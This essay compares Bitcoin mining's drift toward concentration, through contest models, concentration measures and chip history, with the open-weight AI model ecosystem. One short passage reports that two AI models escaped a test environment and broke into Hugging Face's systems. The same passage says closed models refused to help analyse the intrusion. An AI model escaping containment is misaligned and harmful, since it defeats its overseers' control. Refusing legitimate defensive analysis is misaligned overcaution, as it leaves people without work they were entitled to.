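# Why Bitcoin mining became concentrated, and whether open-weight AI will follow

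## How mining and open-weight models work, and how concentration is measured

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no company or central bank behind it. Miners keep its record of payments and earn new bitcoins for the work. In 2009 a hobbyist could mine on a home computer. In September 2026 a single company, Bitdeer, mined 1,355 bitcoins, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer's September Bitcoin Output Rises 200% From Year Earlier* (2026). That is about a tenth of the bitcoins the network was due to issue that month. Mining became more concentrated even though anyone can still do it without approval. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are open in much the same way today, and many of their supporters hope this will prevent a few firms from controlling AI. Mining gives us a reason to doubt that openness is enough. The strength of that reason depends on why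 mining became concentrated and whether the same forces act on open-weight models.

### One round of mining

*Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper in which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed the currency, describes a cycle that the network repeats continuously. First, someone broadcasts a payment. Each miner then collects the payments it has received into a block and adds one at the top that pays the miner.

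Bitcoin gives the right to add a block to whoever first solves a puzzle by repeated guessing, a scheme called proof of work. Each block has an 80-byte header containing a fingerprint of the previous block, a fingerprint of the new payments and a number the miner can choose freely. The miner runs the header through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into what looks like a random number, here between 0 and 2²⁵⁶ − 1. If the result is below a certain target, the puzzle is solved. If not, the miner changes the freely chosen number and tries again, because nobody knows a way to steer the result. *Block Chain*, a page of Bitcoin's developer documentation, gives the example of a target set at half the maximum, where one guess in two succeeds on average. In late November 2026, about one guess in 6 × 10²³ succeeded.

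Each guess is independent, so a miner who has failed for a year is no closer to finding a block than one who started this morning. A miner's chance of finding the next block is therefore its share of all the guesses being made. Hash rate, the usual measure of mining power, is the number of guesses per second made by one miner or by the whole network. Checking someone else's solution takes a single hash.

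A miner who finds a block broadcasts it to the others. They check that its payments are valid and that nobody has already spent the same coins, then accept it by including its hash in the header of the next block they work on. Sometimes two miners find a block at almost the same moment. The rest work on whichever block reached them first until someone extends one of the two. The other block is then dropped, and its finder earns nothing. Because each block contains the hash of the one before, anyone who wants to alter an old payment has to redo the work on that block and every later one, faster than everyone else adds new blocks.

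A miner whose block stays in the chain collects a subsidy of new bitcoins, currently 3.125, plus any fees the payers attached. Fees currently add little. *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), a review of two weeks of blocks by the small data site BTC Mining Markets, found that they added 0.61 per cent to the subsidy.

### Why more computing power brings no extra bitcoins

If the target were fixed, doubling the hash rate would double the rate at which blocks and new coins are produced, so Bitcoin's software adjusts it. At one block every ten minutes, 2,016 blocks would take two weeks. After every 2,016 blocks, each computer that checks the chain divides two weeks by the time the blocks actually took, then multiplies the difficulty, a number proportional to the guesses needed per block, by the result. A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter.

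On 27 November 2026 the last 2,016 blocks had taken 13.0 days, and difficulty rose by 7.61 per cent. A miner with unchanged machines could expect 7.08 per cent less from that moment on (1 ÷ 1.0761 ≈ 0.929). The arithmetic is short. Ten-minute blocks come to 144 a day, and 144 × 3.125 is 450 bitcoins a day, so:

*a miner's expected daily subsidy = 450 × (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate)*

The new difficulty corresponded to about 1,038.6 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses). A miner with one petahash per second, a thousandth of an exahash, could therefore expect 450 ÷ 1,038,600, or about 0.000433 bitcoins a day, which matches the figure from BTC Mining Markets. Some of the 7.61 per cent may have been chance, because the hash rate has to be inferred from how fast blocks arrive, and the time for 2,016 blocks varies randomly by about 2 per cent in either direction.

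If 100 equal machines share 450 bitcoins a day, each earns 4.5. If 100 more join, blocks come every five minutes for a week, and each machine still earns 4.5 a day. Once 2,016 blocks have been mined, difficulty doubles, and each of the 200 machines earns 2.25 a day.

So extra computing power brings extra coins only until the next difficulty adjustment. In the two weeks to 27 November, miners found 154.9 blocks a day instead of the target of 144, which made about 34 extra bitcoins a day. Because the subsidy halves after every 210,000 blocks, finding blocks faster brings the next halving closer without changing the eventual total of bitcoins.

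The prize is fixed in bitcoins, so its dollar value changes with the price. Between 29 October and 27 November 2026 the price fell from $81,287 to $59,864, which cut the value of a day's 450 coins from about $36.6 million to $26.9 million. Computing power follows that value only loosely. In the second half of November the hash rate rose even though the price fell by almost 7 per cent. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that difficulty, which adjusts to computing power, fell from a record 155.97 trillion in October 2025 to 124.93 trillion in June 2026, then rose to 148.36 trillion in October. The blog post *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) attributes a visible dip in mid-2021 to China's crackdown on miners.

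A fixed schedule sets every part of the mining reward except fees. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, argue that fees depend on how many people want to make payments, how much they mind waiting and how many payments the network can carry, and that miners' investment changes none of these. If they are right, miners as a group cannot increase the total reward by buying more machines, and any share one miner gains is lost by others. In most industries, investment can increase the total reward. A firm that bakes more bread can feed more people, and a firm that serves more AI answers may find more users for them.

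### The life of an open-weight model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. A developer who builds one from scratch starts with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of words. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, the developer trains the model to answer questions or carry out tasks by giving it examples of good answers, and by having it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed.

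Open and closed models are made the same way and differ in how they are released. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can copy them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers also publish the training code and information about the training data. Someone who has only the weights can change the model but cannot rebuild it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

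After a developer releases a model, others can adapt it. The model trained from scratch is the base model, and an adapted version is a derivative. Fine-tuning means training the model a little more on a smaller body of material, such as legal documents. Quantizing means storing each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of developers who specialise in this work and operate between the makers of base models and the users.

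The last step is hosting. Large models need more memory than a home computer has, so a host loads the weights onto its own machines and sells access to the model. Several hosts can offer the same model, since each has its own copy of the weights.

One case from 2026 involved most of these steps. Z.ai, a Chinese company, trained a model called GLM-5.2 and published the weights. Nvidia, the American chip company, made a quantized version. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish analyzing an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then did the analysis with Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2.

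### What "permissionless" covers

Arnosti and Weinberg call a system permissionless when its users can anonymously join and leave as they please. Mining fits this definition because there is no register of miners, and the rest of the network accepts any valid block, regardless of who sent it. Nakamoto summed up the intention as "one-CPU-one-vote", where a CPU is the main processor of an ordinary computer.

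The network would accept a block from a home computer as readily as one from Bitdeer, but the home computer would be very unlikely to find one. If it made 100 million guesses a second, its owner would wait about 200 million years, on average, for a block at the difficulty of late November 2026.

Only some of the steps in making and using open-weight models are permissionless. Anyone can download, adapt and host a model without first applying to the developer, provided they follow any conditions in the licence. Training one from scratch is broadly open to anyone in law, but the cost limits who can do it. Training also scales down less well than mining. Someone with a thousandth of the money for a mining fleet can buy roughly a thousandth of the fleet and expect a thousandth of the reward, but a thousandth of a training run would not attract a thousandth of the users, because very few people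 would want the resulting model.

Cheap, open entry does not guarantee dispersion, and Bitcoin's early history is the best evidence for this. In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) worked out which early addresses belonged to the same person, partly from patterns in seemingly random strings produced by the mining software. They checked the result against forum posts in which people revealed their own addresses. The method correctly linked 99.87 per cent of 2,982 pairs of addresses that shared an owner and correctly separated 99.35 per cent of 13,308 pairs that did not.

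Sixty-four miners mined most of the bitcoins produced between the launch in January 2009 and February 2011, when a bitcoin first reached one dollar. Nakamoto frequently held a majority of the computing power until December 2009. In early October 2010 another miner, one of the first to use graphics chips, could have overpowered the network during five separate six-hour periods. Blackburn and colleagues found no sign that anyone did.

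Mining was therefore already concentrated in the hobbyist years, but this was because there were so few participants, and the concentration declined as others joined. Nakamoto lost the top place within the period, and thousands of small miners arrived in 2010 and early 2011. Large shares were hard to keep when any newcomer with a decent computer could reduce them. In mining today, large shares last, and the reasons for this need explaining.

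### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in per cent, it ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. (Longpre and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1.) If three parties hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized parties that would produce the same value, which is often easier to picture. Here it is about 2.6.

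The Nakamoto coefficient, a cruder measure, is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half of the total. The threshold is half because proof of work is vulnerable to a miner, or a group acting together, with most of the hash rate. They can build an alternative version of recent history faster than everyone else extends the real one, which lets them reverse a payment and spend the coins again. Nakamoto calculated the odds for an attacker with a share *q* of the computing power against honest miners with *p* = 1 − *q*. An attacker who is *z* blocks behind will eventually catch up with probability (*q*/*p*)ᶻ if *q* is smaller than *p*, and with certainty otherwise.

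A seller can protect against an attacker with less than half of the mining power by waiting for more blocks to be added after a payment, but waiting stops helping once the attacker has half. To push the risk below one in a thousand, the seller has to wait for 5 blocks if the attacker has 10 per cent of the power, 24 blocks at 30 per cent, and 340 blocks, more than two days, at 45 per cent. The danger therefore grows well before anyone reaches half.

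In the example of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the coefficient depends on whether exactly half is enough. The strict definition requires more than half, so the largest party needs a partner and the coefficient is 2. If half is enough, the coefficient is 1. There is some case for that reading, since an attacker with exactly half eventually catches up in Nakamoto's formula. If one percentage point moves from the second party to the largest, making the shares 51, 29 and 20, the coefficient is 1 on either reading, while the HHI rises only from 3,800 to 3,842.

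The two measures can rank markets in opposite orders. If one miner has 51 per cent and forty-nine others have 1 per cent each, the HHI is 2,650 and the coefficient is 1. If three miners have 34, 33 and 33 per cent, the HHI is higher, at 3,334, but the coefficient is 2 because none of them can rewrite the blockchain alone. The first market is plainly worse for the security of a currency.

That argument does not apply to open-weight models. A developer with 51 per cent of downloads cannot outvote the others or alter the copies that people already have. A Nakamoto coefficient is still a handy description of concentration among model developers, but passing half of downloads has no particular effect. The HHI suits the concerns that do apply, such as how many alternatives a user has and how much the market would lose if one developer stopped publishing.

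Both numbers also depend on the period they cover. Blackburn and colleagues found many periods of days or weeks in early Bitcoin when no miner had a majority overall, but one miner did for hours at a time. They used how often a single miner found several blocks in a row to estimate that the network, excluding Nakamoto, was about as dispersed as a network of five equal miners.

### The layers

In both fields, concentration can be measured separately for several groups. Chip makers sell the hardware, which for mining means ASICs, chips that can do only one computation, and for AI means mostly graphics processors and similar chips. Machine owners buy the hardware and find a site and electricity for it. Mining also has pools, operators that combine the guesses of many owners and divide the rewards by work done. In AI, model developers decide whether to release another model and on what terms,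 and hosts set the price of using existing models.

Suppose a hundred owners each have 1 per cent of the world's mining machines, all bought from the same chip maker. Fifty owners send their guesses to one pool, thirty to a second and twenty to a third. In AI, suppose twenty hosts of equal size serve models from two developers, one with 70 per cent of use and the other with 30 per cent.

| Layer | Invented shares | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient |
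|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers (mining) | one with 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Owners of mining machines | a hundred with 1% each | 100 | 51 |
| Pools | 50%, 30%, 20% | 3,800 | 2 |
| Model developers | 70%, 30% | 5,800 | 1 |
| Hosts | twenty with 5% each | 500 | 11 |

Ownership in this mining industry is highly dispersed, while chip making is a monopoly. Both measurements are correct, but their importance depends on how easily people can switch. An owner who distrusts a pool can move the machines to another one, but has no alternative if the only chip maker doubles its price. A customer of one host can buy the same model from another. If the larger developer stops publishing, all twenty hosts can keep running the weights they have, but none can offer a successor.

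Measured concentration in Bitcoin mining also depends on which layer is counted. Arnosti and Weinberg noted that four pools accounted for more than half of all blocks in 2018, while a separate study counted eleven large organisations behind more than half of the computing power. Individual owners are still well short of a majority. Bitdeer has a tenth. MARA Holdings, another large mining company, mined 24.4 bitcoins a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026), or about 5 per cent of the 450 scheduled to be issued each day.

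Ownership is also hard to define exactly. Bitdeer's total includes coins mined by its machines in other companies' buildings. NewsBTC's *Bitdeer Reports 1,355 Bitcoin Mined In September While Building AI Capacity* (2026) lists 28.7 exahashes of "co-mining" alongside the 82.3 that Bitdeer uses to mine for itself, with a warning against combining the two.

For models, the hard part of measuring concentration is deciding whom to credit for a download. When someone downloads Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, the download can count for Nvidia, which made that file, or for Z.ai, which trained the model. Longpre and colleagues regard both choices as valid and use the second for some of their analyses. The choice can change the result greatly. If ten adapters of the same base model each have a tenth of all downloads, the HHI is 1,000 when the adapters get the credit and 10,000 when the base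 model's developer does.

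## Why small cost advantages become large shares in a contest for a fixed prize

Large shares in mining may now last partly because some miners pay less than others for electricity, cooling, land and labour. Even a small cost advantage can give a miner a large share. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a miner whose costs are 10 per cent below the level at which mining stops being profitable ends up with 10 per cent of the world's mining power, however many competitors it has.

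### The share formula

The model covers a single round of investment. Each miner decides how much guessing power to buy, and the miners then divide a prize of fixed value in proportion to what they bought. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who described it in 1980. Miner *i* buys an amount *q*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, which covers everything from machines to wages. If *R* is the prize and *Q* is the total that all miners buy, then:

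*profit of miner i = R × (qᵢ ÷ Q) − cᵢ × qᵢ*

The model's equilibrium is a set of purchases at which no miner could gain by buying more or less while the others' purchases stay the same.

Every unit of power earns *R*/*Q*. A miner who adds a unit collects that amount, but the addition also makes *Q* larger, so every unit already running earns slightly less. Rivals bear most of this loss. The miner bears a part equal to its own share of the total, *x*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ/*Q*. The net gain from one more unit is therefore (*R*/*Q*) × (1 − *x*ᵢ), and the miner stops buying when this has fallen to the unit's cost, *c*ᵢ. Writing *c*∗ for *R*/*Q* and rearranging gives the share formula:

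*xᵢ = 1 − cᵢ ÷ c∗*

The break-even cost is *c*∗. A miner whose cost is *c*∗ or more buys nothing, since even its first unit would not be profitable. Because the shares must add up to one, *c*∗ is the sum of the active miners' costs divided by *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of active miners.

Suppose one miner has a cost of 0.8 and ten others have a cost of 1. The costs sum to 10.8, so *c*∗ is 1.08. The low-cost miner's share is 1 − 0.8/1.08, or about 26 per cent, and each of the others has about 7.4 per cent. If all eleven had the same cost, each would have 9.1 per cent, so a 20 per cent cost advantage nearly triples the miner's share.

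The cheap miner stops expanding before it takes everything because each machine it adds reduces the earnings of those it already has. Each unit of power earns 1.08. When the cheap miner, which has 26 per cent of the power, adds a unit, its existing machines lose 26 per cent of that amount. The miner gains only 0.80, which is what the unit cost. A rival with 7.4 per cent of the power loses much less this way and gains 1.00, which is also its cost. This effect is the only limit on a miner's growth in this model, and it is weak when the miner is small, so a miner with a cost advantage has to become large before expansion stops being profitable.

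More competition barely changes this. With 1,000 rivals instead of ten, each at a cost of 1, *c*∗ falls to 1.0008. The newcomers take share mostly from other rivals, so each rival now has 0.08 per cent while the cheap miner still has 20 per cent.

Mining becomes an oligopoly when several miners have low costs, not just one. In the market with one low-cost miner and 1,000 rivals, it would still take 376 miners acting together to pass half of the mining power. But if five miners have a cost of 0.8, the break-even cost is 5 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 1. Each of the five holds 20 per cent, and nobody with a cost of 1 mines, however many of them there are. By Arnosti and Weinberg's rule, a miner stays out if the percentages by which each cheaper miner undercuts it add up to 100 or more.

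In another of the paper's examples, the miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, so every miner's cost is less than double the lowest. Only the seven miners with the lowest costs take part, and the first two hold more than two thirds of the mining power.

### What the formula implies about money

Nobody outside a mining company knows its full costs, but anyone can estimate the break-even cost by dividing miners' total revenue by their total guesses. Arnosti and Weinberg calculated a break-even cost of about 93 cents per exahash for 13 October 2020. The same calculation for late November 2026, using $26.9 million a day in new coins and 1,038.6 exahashes a second, gives about 30 cents.

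The formula then converts shares into costs. Bitdeer has about a tenth of the network, so its cost should be about 27 cents per exahash. MARA has a little over 5 per cent, so its cost should be a little over 28 cents. If the model is right, a cost difference of about 5 per cent is enough to make one company nearly twice the size of the other. These costs are inferred from the formula, so they are not evidence for it, and Arnosti and Weinberg do not compare its predictions with miners' actual costs.

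Miners' profits differ even more than their shares. A miner's revenue is *R* × *x*ᵢ and its spending is *c*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ × *Q*, so its profit is *R* × *x*ᵢ × (1 − *c*ᵢ/*c*∗). The term in brackets equals the miner's share, *x*ᵢ, so the profit is *R* × *x*ᵢ². In the example with ten rivals, the cheap miner is 3.5 times the size of each rival and earns 12.25 times the profit. With 1,000 rivals, it has a fifth of the machines and earns about 98 per cent of the industry's profit.

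The miners' combined profit is *R* times the sum of their squared shares, which is *R* times the HHI on its scale from 0 to 1. Total profit is therefore proportional to concentration among the owners of machines. With one low-cost miner and ten rivals, the HHI is 0.122, so miners as a group keep 12.2 per cent of the prize and spend the rest. Five equal miners would keep 20 per cent.

This contradicts a common assumption that miners spend as much as they earn. The website Digiconomist, for example, has used that assumption to estimate Bitcoin's electricity consumption from mining revenue. Arnosti and Weinberg argue that the estimate is probably too high, because miners keep some profit and the largest miners tend to be those who pay least. The correction for profit is modest unless ownership is very concentrated. In the market with 1,000 rivals, it is 4 per cent.

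### When size itself lowers costs

So far we have assumed that a large miner pays the same for its last machine as for its first. In practice, cooling and power equipment can cost less per machine at a large site. A large miner may also lose fewer blocks when two miners find one at the same time, because it starts building on its own block immediately and has a better chance of finding the next. Some miners might also profit from holding back a block they have found, which works better for large miners.

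The 2018 version of Arnosti and Weinberg's paper represents all such advantages with one number, α. Rewards are proportional to *q*ᵢ raised to the power α, so α = 1 gives the contest described above. With α = 1.1, a miner who spends twice as much as another receives 2.14 times the reward.

Such a small change puts a floor under the size of every miner. An extra unit of power is now worth more, so each active miner spends more, and its spending in equilibrium comes to α × *x*ᵢ × (1 − *x*ᵢ) × *R*. No miner will take part at a loss, so this cannot exceed its revenue, *x*ᵢ × *R*. Dividing both by *x*ᵢ × *R* gives α × (1 − *x*ᵢ) ≤ 1, and therefore:

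*xᵢ ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ α*

For α = 1.1, the minimum share is 1 − 1/1.1, or one eleventh, so there can be at most 11 miners even if all have identical costs. With exactly 11, each spends all its revenue. A miner with a 5 per cent share would have to spend 104.5 per cent of its revenue to satisfy the same condition. Even α = 100/99, which makes the second unit of mining power only 1.4 per cent cheaper than the first, limits the number of miners to 100.

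Cost differences add to the effect. If one active miner's costs are 20 per cent below another's, the lower-cost miner must hold at least 20 per cent of the market when α is 1, and at least 27 per cent when α is 1.1.

Economies of scale also make the order of entry matter. Without them, a cheaper newcomer can always enter, because it can start small. With α = 1.1 and 11 established miners at a cost of 1, a newcomer with costs 8 per cent lower cannot make a profit at any size. If it starts small, it misses the savings from scale, and if it starts large, it lowers everyone's reward, including its own. Early entrants could therefore continue to dominate such an industry after they are no longer the most efficient.

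The effect may be weaker than α = 1.1 implies. MARA has a little over 5 per cent of the network. If it covers its costs and the model describes the industry, α cannot be above about 1.06, and every smaller miner that breaks even lowers that ceiling. Savings might well be substantial up to the size of one large site and then stop, which a single α cannot represent. Arnosti and Weinberg do not estimate α, and the 2022 published version of their paper leaves out the part of the model that uses it. That version assumes costs are proportional to size and notes that economies of scale would increase concentration further.

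According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), little is known about whether an equilibrium exists when returns increase with size and the contestants differ. The minimum share applies to any equilibrium, but there may not be one. For α above 2, there is no equilibrium in which each miner settles on a definite amount.

### When cheap power runs out

In the basic model, a miner with cheap electricity can buy unlimited amounts at the same price. Miners do gravitate towards regions with cheap energy (Scharnowski and Shi, *Bitcoin blackout*), but each region's supply is limited. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) note in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* that large miners need wholesale contracts with energy providers, and that these contracts cap how much they can use. They argue that the caps leave room for less efficient miners and that earlier work therefore overstated how concentrated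 mining must become.

Their model replaces the fixed cost per unit with one that rises as the miner grows. If *h*ᵢ is the miner's hash rate, its next unit costs *c*ᵢ + γ × *h*ᵢ, where γ measures how tight the limit is. The limit is soft: a miner can always expand, but each addition costs more than the last. With *H* for the total hash rate, miner *i* stops growing when:

*(R ÷ H) × (1 − hᵢ ÷ H) = cᵢ + γ × hᵢ*

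The left side is unchanged. A miner's own share of the total and its rising costs now both limit its growth. The table applies the formula to the earlier examples, with a prize of 1 and γ set to 1 for illustration.

| Miners | Each cheap miner, no limit | Each cheap miner, with limit | Each dearer miner, no limit | Each dearer miner, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.8, ten at 1 | 25.9% | 18.1% | 7.4% | 8.2% |
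| five at 0.8, ten at 1 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 3.3% |

In the first row, the cheap miner's last unit costs 0.96 instead of 0.80, so most of its advantage is gone by the time it stops adding capacity. In the second row, the five cheap miners no longer shut out the other ten, who together get a third of the market.

A limit on power applies most naturally to a single site, but a company can own several sites or run machines in other companies' buildings, as Bitdeer does. Capponi and colleagues argue that an established miner has no inherent advantage over a newcomer in opening another site, because doubling the hash rate only doubles the expected reward. That is true if both can get equally good contracts and loans. If experience or access to capital helps a company secure the next cheap site, limits on individual sites will do little to spread ownership.

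Capponi and colleagues also fitted the model to figures for January 2020 to April 2021. They assumed 20 miners, with costs spaced evenly from the best available machine's cost up to the break-even cost. The largest miner then has 10 per cent of the network. But the model gives that share for any 20 miners with costs spaced evenly up to break-even, so the figure is not evidence of how concentrated mining really was.

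### Who gains from better machines

Capponi and colleagues conclude that new mining machines help miners who are behind more than those already ahead. Their model adds an earlier stage in which miners can replace some of their old machines with the latest ones. Replacing machines has its own costs, such as installation and lost mining time. In equilibrium, every active miner replaces the same fraction of its machines, and those with the worst equipment save the most.

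Suppose new machines could mine at a cost of 0.7, but replacement is difficult enough that each miner closes only half the gap between its current cost and 0.7. The miner at 0.8 cuts its cost to 0.75, and the ten at 1 cut theirs to 0.85. The lower-cost miner's advantage shrinks from 20 per cent to about 12 per cent, and its share falls from 26 per cent to 19 per cent even with no limits on power. Limits on power strengthen the effect, because small miners have more room to expand when their costs fall. Some large miners may earn less after everyone upgrades than they did before.

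This result depends heavily on its assumptions. In the model, everyone can buy the same machine, and the difficulty of replacing old ones rises in step with the gap to be closed, so everyone closes the same fraction of it. The surveys that Capponi and colleagues cite suggest that access to hardware is less equal. Small miners worried much more than large ones about finding the capital to upgrade, and they complained that it was hard to get new equipment promptly. According to the abstract of the 2023 version of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, investment disperses mining unless larger miners have a significant advantage in acquiring hardware. Whether they do depends largely on how a few chip makers choose to sell it.

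Tracking miners' shares for a year after a new machine is released would help to settle whether the equalising effect is stronger than large miners' early access and bulk discounts. It probably is if small miners gain share, and probably isn't if large miners do.

### Evidence for and against the limits

The two models give different results when the prize changes. Without limits on power, halving the prize makes every miner buy half as much, so their shares stay the same. With limits, a smaller prize gives the cheapest miners a larger share. In the table's first example, halving the prize would raise the cheap miner's share from 18.1 to 20.7 per cent.

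Concentration seems to move in the direction that limits would imply. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found that mining became more concentrated in bad times and less concentrated in good ones. Capponi and colleagues also cite reports from China that many small mining farms closed after Bitcoin's subsidy halved in 2020.

Limits on power are only one possible reason. Arnosti and Weinberg acknowledge that their model does not clearly distinguish the one-time cost of a machine from the cost of running it. A miner who already owns an inefficient machine will switch it off when the price of bitcoin is low and back on when the price recovers. If small miners own most of the inefficient machines, concentration will rise in a slump even if cheap power is unlimited. A better test is whether the large miners with the lowest costs grow as fast as the network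 in a long boom. If they do, their power supply is evidently not holding them back.

Capponi and colleagues tested a different prediction, about the network's total hash rate. It should rise in proportion to rewards if there are no limits, but roughly with their square root if limits are tight, so that a 10 per cent increase in rewards would add about 5 per cent to the hash rate. They compared changes in the hash rate over three months with changes in rewards over the previous three, using 102 observations between January 2017 and April 2021. A 10 per cent increase in rewards was associated with an increase of about 3 per cent in the hash rate. The estimated exponent was 0.29, or 0.34 when they used the price of bitcoin instead of rewards. Proportional growth would give an exponent of 1, and square-root growth 0.5.

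The response was clearly weak, even weaker than the paper's model can explain. For a given set of active miners, the model's formula always produces an exponent between 0.5 and 1, and with the values chosen to match Bitcoin it comes to about 0.73. The paper notes that the exponent would fall to a third, in line with the estimate, if costs rose more steeply with size. But the match is weaker evidence for the model if the model has to be adjusted to produce it.

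The sample is also effectively smaller than its 102 observations, because three-month changes measured every two weeks overlap heavily. Together they span only about sixteen separate quarters.

A more serious difficulty is that three months may be too short, because miners have to order machines, wait for delivery and install them. Capponi and colleagues describe how the hash rate kept climbing in early 2018 while the price fell, apparently because machines ordered during the boom were still arriving. In late 2020 the price soared, but a shortage of machines held the hash rate back. Falling prices can also have a weak effect because a miner who has already paid for a specialised machine has reason to keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work–Based Cryptocurrencies* shows that mining power responds less to adverse price changes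 in currencies that need specialised hardware.

Delivery delays and sunk costs could therefore produce a low exponent over three months even if every miner had unlimited cheap power. A test over two or three years, adjusted for improvements in machines, would better distinguish these causes from limits on power. If the exponent approached 1, the delay was temporary and the basic model would look sound. If it stayed well below 1, limits on power would be the likelier cause.

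Another test uses company accounts. In the basic model, a miner's profit is *R* × *x*ᵢ² and its revenue is *R* × *x*ᵢ, so its profit margin should equal its share of the network. A company with 5 per cent of the network should keep five cents of every dollar it earns, after paying for its machines and capital. With limits on power, margins are wider than shares, because a miner's earlier units cost less than its last one. In the table's first example, the cheap miner has 18 per cent of the network and a margin of 25 per cent. Small miners that earn wide margins year after year without expanding would be good evidence for limits. The comparison would need care, because mining machines can lose value quickly and accountants have some choice in how they spread the cost over time.

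A rough comparison counts against the simplest reading of the share formula, in which electricity is the only cost. Capponi and colleagues put the electricity cost of the best machine in early 2021 at 3.55 cents a day per terahash per second, while average revenue since January 2020 had been 16.7 cents. With those figures, the formula would give the owner of such machines 79 per cent of the network, but no known owner has come near that share. Either machines and other expenses took up most of the difference between revenue and electricity cost, or something other than cost stopped the cheapest miners from growing.

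The two models differ in how concentrated mining becomes. In both, miners with lower costs are larger, and miners whose costs are too high are excluded. Limits on cheap power make the largest miners smaller and let more of the others survive, but they do not bring back home miners whose costs are above break-even.

### The assumptions behind the results

All of this depends on a prize that the contestants cannot enlarge, which *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019) also assumes. Fees could complicate this if they grow. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (Levy, Weinberg and Zhou, 2025) adds a second stage in which miners sell the space in their blocks to people making payments. A large enough miner might gain by leaving some of its space unsold to keep fees high, and the prize would then depend partly on its own choices. While fees stay as small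 as they are now, a fixed prize is a good approximation.

Arnosti and Weinberg consider it plausible that the price of bitcoin would fall if control by a few miners made the network seem less secure. Large miners would then have a reason to limit their own growth, and the basic model would overstate concentration. They leave this effect out because they think speculation drives most changes in the price.

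The share formula also requires rewards to be proportional, or nearly proportional, to effort. Bitcoin's puzzle ensures this for honest miners, except that larger miners have a small advantage when two blocks tie. The formula would not apply to a contest that the best entry always wins, because a slightly better entry could take the whole prize.

Finally, one miner's work must be of no use to another, as in Bitcoin, where a failed guess helps nobody else find a block. A low-cost miner pushes out a higher-cost one because its purchases drive down *c*∗ until the other can no longer break even. If the prize grew in step with total effort, each unit of power would earn the same amount no matter how many others were running, and a low-cost miner could expand without pushing anyone out. If contestants could also build on one another's work, as a developer can with a rival's published weights, one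 contestant's spending might lower the others' costs.

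## Why a few companies make the chips

Every miner has to pay for machines, and most buy them from the same company. In June 2024, machines from Bitmain, a Chinese chip designer, provided 82 per cent of the computing power in a survey of 46 mining firms, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Fifteen years earlier, nobody made machines specifically for mining.

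### From home computers to single-purpose chips

A machine makes one guess by running the block header twice through a hash function called SHA-256. A home computer's main processor can do this, but much of its circuitry is for other work and uses power without helping. Miners moved in steps to hardware with less of this unneeded circuitry. The dates and most of the measurements in the table come from *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017), which draws largely on a forum where early miners compared equipment. The 130 watts in the first row is Intel's rating for the processor.

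| Hardware | In use from | Example | Guesses per second | Watts | Joules per billion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor (CPU) | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990x | 33 million | 130 | about 3,900 |
| Graphics card (GPU) | September 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 675 million | 200 | about 300 |
| Programmable chip (FPGA) | June 2011 | board with four Xilinx chips | 860 million | 39 | 45 |
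| Early ASIC | January 2013 | ASICMiner USB stick | 330 million | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Later ASIC | mid-2015 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 1,323 | 0.098 |

Graphics cards do many small calculations at once, which suits mining because no guess depends on another. Anyone who could assemble a PC could use them, and enthusiasts hung five cards over one cheap motherboard. An FPGA is a chip whose internal wiring the user can reprogram. The FPGA board in the table cost $1,060, while a graphics card about four fifths as fast cost $450, so the board's electricity savings took a year or two to cover its higher price. The first ASICs arrived nineteen months after the first FPGA software. Compared with a graphics card, the ASIC USB stick used about a fortieth of the energy per guess and cost less than a quarter as much for the same speed.

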